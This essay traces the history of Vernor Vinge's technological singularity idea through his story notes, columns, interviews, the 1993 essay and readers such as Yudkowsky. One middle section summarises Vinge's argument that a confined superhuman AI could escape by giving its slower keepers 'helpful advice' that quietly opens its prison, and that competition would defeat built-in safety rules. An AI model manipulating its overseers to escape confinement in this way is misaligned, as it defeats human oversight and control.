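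Vinge got a good deal wrong in "The Accomplice", even though the story has no superhuman minds in it. Some of his errors therefore reflect the ordinary difficulty of forecasting. To support the idea of a singularity, he needs to show another kind of failure, in which the writer can't even form the right guesses.

### A constraint, or one writer's habit?

In 2003 Vinge told Blaschke that the singularity had "put a powerful constraint on how I write stories". He had always liked interstellar empires, but he now expected them only after the human era, and neither he nor his readers were post-human. He named two "obvious work-arounds", a huge disaster and the Zones. A disaster lets a writer mix old and new technology in ways that can still be described, while the Zones let him adjust the limit on progress as a plot requires. He added that other writers of hard science fiction often introduce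 something to keep superhumans away or under control.

The SF Encyclopedia has examples of other writers doing the same. In Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005), characters who remain essentially human watch the singularity from outside, and people of low intelligence play a similar role in Poul Anderson's *Brain Wave* (1954). But readers generally like characters they can understand, and writers would probably include them even if superhuman minds were easy to portray.

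No story could settle the question either, because if a novelist wrote a superhuman character whom everyone could follow, Vinge could always say that the character wasn't superhuman. The case for the constraint has to rest on the argument that such minds can't be written. The stories are good evidence only that Vinge believed in the constraint and worked hard to get around it.

The stories do fit a weaker claim that Vinge made in a 1998 reply, which Hanson posted to a mailing list (Hanson 1998, *Singularity*). Vinge said that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier advances. He insisted that this put no restriction on what the post-human world might be like, and he enjoyed speculating about it. A writer who holds that view can reasonably put gods at the edge of the galaxy and tell a story about a boy and his pet nearer the middle, though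 he has to assume that the gods will leave the boy some freedom to act.

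## What the notes add to Vinge's essays and interviews, and who read them

Vinge also described the singularity in a magazine column, an essay, several talks and many interviews. In January 2001, ten months before the *Collected Stories* came out, he told Locus that the idea came to him on a scientific panel in 1982. He thought that if people ever created a human-equivalent intelligence, things would very soon be very different, and the result would be "in some sense unknowable" because the creative impetus would no longer come from us. He said he first used the term "technological singularity" on that panel. Two years after the Locus interview, he told Blaschke that the panel was part of the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, at Carnegie Mellon University.

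The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction prints this part of the Locus interview. The dictionary's earliest example of the word comes from Vinge's opinion column in the January 1983 issue of Omni, a popular science magazine. Given the cover date, he almost certainly wrote the column in 1982, which fits his memory of the panel. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, on his website, Vinge calls the column "My first in-print fling at the Singularity".

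The column and the 1987 commentary share most of a sentence, in which Vinge writes that once greater intelligences exist "human history will have reached a kind of singularity" and the world will pass beyond our understanding. In Omni he compares the transition to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". In the paperback he instead describes a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied. The black hole comparison conveys that we can't see in but doesn't explain why. The later wording describes why forecasting fails, and it leaves open the possibility that somebody will find the new models. Another phrase from the column, "intelligences greater than our own", was still in use in 2001, when the Publishers Weekly reviewer quoted it in describing the Tor book.

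Vinge published his claim that the singularity troubled other writers before he published an account of his own difficulty with it. In Omni, he wrote that the singularity "haunts a number of science-fiction writers" and rules out realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future. He added that anyone setting a story more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between. His personal history, including Campbell's rejection letter, followed four years later.

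In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described the writers' trouble as a symptom of a change affecting everyone. He thought that hard science fiction writers had perhaps felt it first, because they try to write specific stories about all that technology may do, and had come up against "an opaque wall across the future". He expected the trouble to spread to other creative work, and had heard comic book writers worry about how to produce spectacular effects once technology could make any visible effect commonplace. He also expected automation to take over higher and higher level jobs. Radical ideas, which took decades to sink in when he began writing, now seemed to take about eighteen months, although he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination as he got older.

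Vinge's evidence about the writers is thin. To show that recognition of the coming "cataclysm" spread from the 1960s to the 1980s, he cites four works, two of which are his own ("Bookworm, Run!" and the Omni column). The others are a book by the physicist Hannes Alfvén and Greg Bear's story "Blood Music". He had a better case by April 2005, when he told the USENIX conference that about half of modern interstellar adventure had post-human or transhuman characters somewhere in the background (Vinge 2005). That figure was his own estimate, and by then many of those writers had presumably read him.

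### What only the notes contain

Vinge's 1993 essay cites "Bookworm, Run!" only as a numbered reference, dated to its publication in 1966. In the introduction that Barnes & Noble reproduces, he traces the idea back to 1962, when he was in his last year of high school. The essay presents intelligence amplification as the other path to the singularity, which people overlook because they usually imagine an AI project, but the introduction shows that Vinge himself thought of amplification first.

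The essay also leaves out the two people who steered him. His sister found the human hero dull and Campbell thought a similar one was impossible to write, so the published story had the chimpanzee as its hero. Without them, Vinge might have written the human story badly at eighteen and never noticed the problem.

The notes also explain why Vinge uses the word "sadly" in the essay. He tells his NASA audience that galactic empires might once have seemed a matter for post-humans, and that now, "sadly", even interplanetary ones are. In the introduction, he says that as a boy he wanted interstellar empires, or at least interplanetary ones. He still called the loss sad when he spoke to Blaschke in 2003.

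The singularity offered Vinge three of the four things he had wanted as a boy: supercomputers, artificial intelligence and effective immortality. It went against the fourth, so he was not simply believing what he wished to believe, and one could take that as a small point in the idea's favour. Yudkowsky took it that way in 1998, writing that a good philosophy is one that contradicts you.

### What only the essay contains

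Vinge lists four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large networks might "wake up" together with their users. Links between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human intellect directly. The first three depend largely on better hardware, and he based his dates mostly on its steady improvement over the previous decades. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising results within thirty years. Vinge therefore gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arose before 2005 or after 2030.

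Vinge did consider that the singularity might not happen. At a workshop in August 1992 on how to build a thinking machine, most participants agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that hardware as powerful as the brain was ten to forty years away. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believe, in which case the machines of the day might fall short of the brain by ten orders of magnitude. Vinge thought that if the minority was right, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work needed to continue it. The result would look like a golden age, though progress would have ended.

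Vinge argued that if the singularity can happen, nobody will prevent it. In his view, every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or artistic advantage that a country banning it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

Vinge then considers two ways of keeping a superhuman machine safe, both taken from the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler. One is to confine it and examine its advice before using it. Vinge asks the reader to imagine a prisoner locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would seem like about half a minute to the masters, and over several years the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally open the door. The other is to build rules into the machine's mind. Vinge replies that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than one without them, so competition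 would favour the dangerous version.

The prisoner in this argument is only a fast human, which Vinge calls "weak superhumanity". He doubts that speed is the important part, since a dog's mind running a thousand times faster would still be a dog's. Choosing such a limited prisoner strengthens his case against confinement, because a mind that was better than ours, and not only faster, should find it even easier to get out. His case against rules is weaker because it depends on the claim that making a mind safer always makes it less capable, which he states as an opinion and doesn't try to show.

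Vinge lists the physical extinction of the human race as one possible outcome, and perhaps not the most frightening. Thinking of how people treat animals, he imagines minds of human ability built into devices as components, some with a single-minded dedication that we would now consider madness. He still thinks people can influence what happens because they set the initial conditions, though it may be hard to tell which nudge is the right one, as with an avalanche. He had hoped intelligence amplification would prove clearly safer than AI, but regretfully says he can't conclude that. One of his informal reviewers had objected that amplified individuals would form a sinister elite. Vinge adds that millions of years of deadly competition shaped human brains, and that a mind built from scratch might be kinder.

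Twelve years later, he was somewhat more hopeful about amplification. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) distinguishes a soft takeoff, which lasts years, from a hard takeoff, which might last less than a hundred hours and come without obvious warning. He found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard takeoff. Amplification might help researchers keep up with accelerating events, even if it didn't slow those events down. Since nobody could ban secret military research on it, he wanted much more public research and for as many people as possible to benefit.

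The surviving extracts from the story notes contain almost nothing about any of this. The introduction to "Bookworm, Run!" doesn't mention danger. The 1987 commentary mentions an abyss, but the people at risk of falling into it are novelists. The closest thing to a warning is the 1987 line about unbridled optimism.

This is a little surprising, since the story ends with American officials who feel forced to amplify a person because the Soviets will. The essay makes more or less the same argument about bans twenty-seven years later. Perhaps Vinge left it out of the introduction to avoid giving away the ending.

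### How far to trust the origin story

Vinge told this history decades later, and his memory is the only source for the sister's remark and Campbell's letter. The chimpanzee and cheap fusion power in the printed story partly support his account of the 1962 plan. Vinge's introduction also mentions that Campbell enjoyed the story's references to Randall Garrett.

Vinge volunteers facts that count against him, which makes him easier to believe. For instance, he admits that he was not the first to write about a direct link between mind and computer. In his September 2005 talk, he names Poul Anderson's "Kings Who Die", from the March 1962 issue of If, as the earliest story he knows of about this kind of intelligence amplification. It appeared in the same year that Vinge was describing his plot to his sister.

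The Locus interview is harder to reconcile with the notes. The commentary traces the idea to a failed story from around the 1960s, while in the interview Vinge says it "occurred to" him in 1982. Both can be true if the rejection showed him that he couldn't write a greater mind and the panel led him to a general reason. But in that case the 1987 commentary partly reinterprets the earlier failure in light of the later idea, and Vinge may have felt only disappointment when he opened Campbell's letter.

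Other people had published the central ideas by then, and Vinge quotes them at length in the 1993 essay. In a 1958 tribute to the mathematician John von Neumann, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about ever faster technical progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". So von Neumann had both the word and the idea that human affairs as we know them could not continue beyond that point. Vinge writes that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress, whereas he himself considers superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity.

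That distinction doesn't help him with I. J. Good, a British statistician. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

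Vinge credits Good with capturing the essence of the runaway and complains only that he didn't pursue its most disturbing consequences. In 2003 he told Blaschke that he had "discovered" Good's paper and that it did a very clear-cut job. He may have met some of Good's thinking much earlier. In the essay's list of sources, he clearly recalls hearing in the 1960s about Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", which tells us to treat our inferiors as we would like our superiors to treat us. He could no longer find where Good had written it. The notes alone are not enough reason to treat Vinge's idea as wholly independent of Good's.

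Moravec gave Vinge more credit than Vinge gave himself, remarking in 1999 that Vinge had described self-accelerating AI in the 1960s. "Bookworm, Run!" doesn't support this. The closest it comes to a runaway process is Norman's use of the government's files, which rises from about 10¹⁰ bits a day to 10¹⁴ before anyone works out who is making the requests. Norman copies what people already know, stops when he has all of it, and never designs a more capable version of himself. In the 2001 introduction, Vinge trails off exactly where Good's argument would come in.

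### Yudkowsky and the other readers

The best documented effect of the commentary on a reader appears in a message Yudkowsky posted in September 1998. He had borrowed the 1987 paperback from a library, and on page 47 he reached the sentence about a kind of singularity. He thought first that Vinge was right, and then that he now knew what he would do with the rest of his life. Within months he had published his own essay, "Staring Into the Singularity", and by 1998 he thought large parts of it were wrong.

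This is Yudkowsky's own account, but he wrote it within a few years of the event, and it fits what he did afterwards. In 2000 he co-founded the institute that became MIRI. He read the page that changed his plans in the Baen paperback, several years before Tor published the collection.

He did not take it as a warning. At first, he writes, he was sure that superhuman minds would be ethical and that he would therefore survive and become one. By 1998 he was no longer sure that being ethical would stop them from "taking us apart for spare atoms", but he still thought that heading for the singularity was the only sane course. Page 47 doesn't discuss the dangers of AI, so his later work on them can't have come from it.

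He may not have been the only one. Under the obituary on File 770, a science fiction news site, a commenter writes that reading *True Names and Other Dangers* set the course of their life. The commenter doesn't say whether the commentary or the title novella did it, though the novella seems more likely.

No reviewer treated the 2001 book as potentially life-changing. Publishers Weekly found Vinge's comments an "entertaining counterpoint" to the stories. Kirkus Reviews called the book a "back-of-the-house tour of a career" and mainly noticed the editors in it, with salutes to Campbell, Damon Knight and James Frenkel, who edited the Tor volume. Olson, reviewing it for the New England Science Fiction Association, recommended it highly but didn't mention the notes. He was more interested in "Fast Times at Fairmont High", where the children's skill with computers is becoming slightly incomprehensible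 to their parents. He planned to nominate the story for a Hugo, which it won.

The reviewers had reason to be calm, because by 2001 people who cared about the singularity already knew the argument from Vinge's 1993 essay, and many of them owned the stories too. Brown bought the hardcover because he liked to have favourite works in a durable edition, and he first opened it in 2024, after Vinge died. Even with the notes in front of him, he explained the singularity by quoting the essay.

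Most of the tributes that spring did much the same. Locus' *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024) remembered him for introducing the concept and for his hard science fiction. The headline of Popular Science's *Vernor Vinge, influential sci-fi author who warned of AI ‘Singularity,’ has died* emphasized his warning, which fits the essay far better than the notes. A long comment under *Vernor Vinge, who coined the term "Technological Singularity"* (2024), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, credited the 1993 essay with coining the word, which Vinge had done ten years earlier. The same commenter recalled a talk from about 2009 in which Vinge suggested that you can tell good superhuman beings from bad ones because the bad ones try to draw you ever deeper into their influence, while the good ones send you away better able to manage without them. Another commenter was grateful to Vinge for urging people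 so early to think about how to approach the singularity, but thought the world had largely wasted the chance.

### The forecast in 2026

Vinge did not always keep to the dates he gave in 1993. The LessWrong commenter recalls that by the mid-2000s he was giving the window as 2012 to 2035 in talks. In the Wired interview *Singular Visionary*, he said that within fifty years either the singularity would have happened or people would know in detail why it couldn't.

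In April 2024 Brown thought the AI boom appeared to be validating the essay, only slightly behind schedule. That June, in the University of Houston's *Vernor Vinge Sees our Future*, the mathematician Krešo Josić found "striking accuracy" in the warnings that Vinge and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky gave in *True Names* and its afterword.

The thirty years Vinge allowed in the essay's opening ran out in 2023, and as of December 2026 there is still no machine or person that surpasses human intelligence in every way. But AI systems now outperform most experts at much of mathematics and programming, and are improving quickly. The latest date he expected, 2030, is four years away and looks far more reasonable than it did to most people in 1993.
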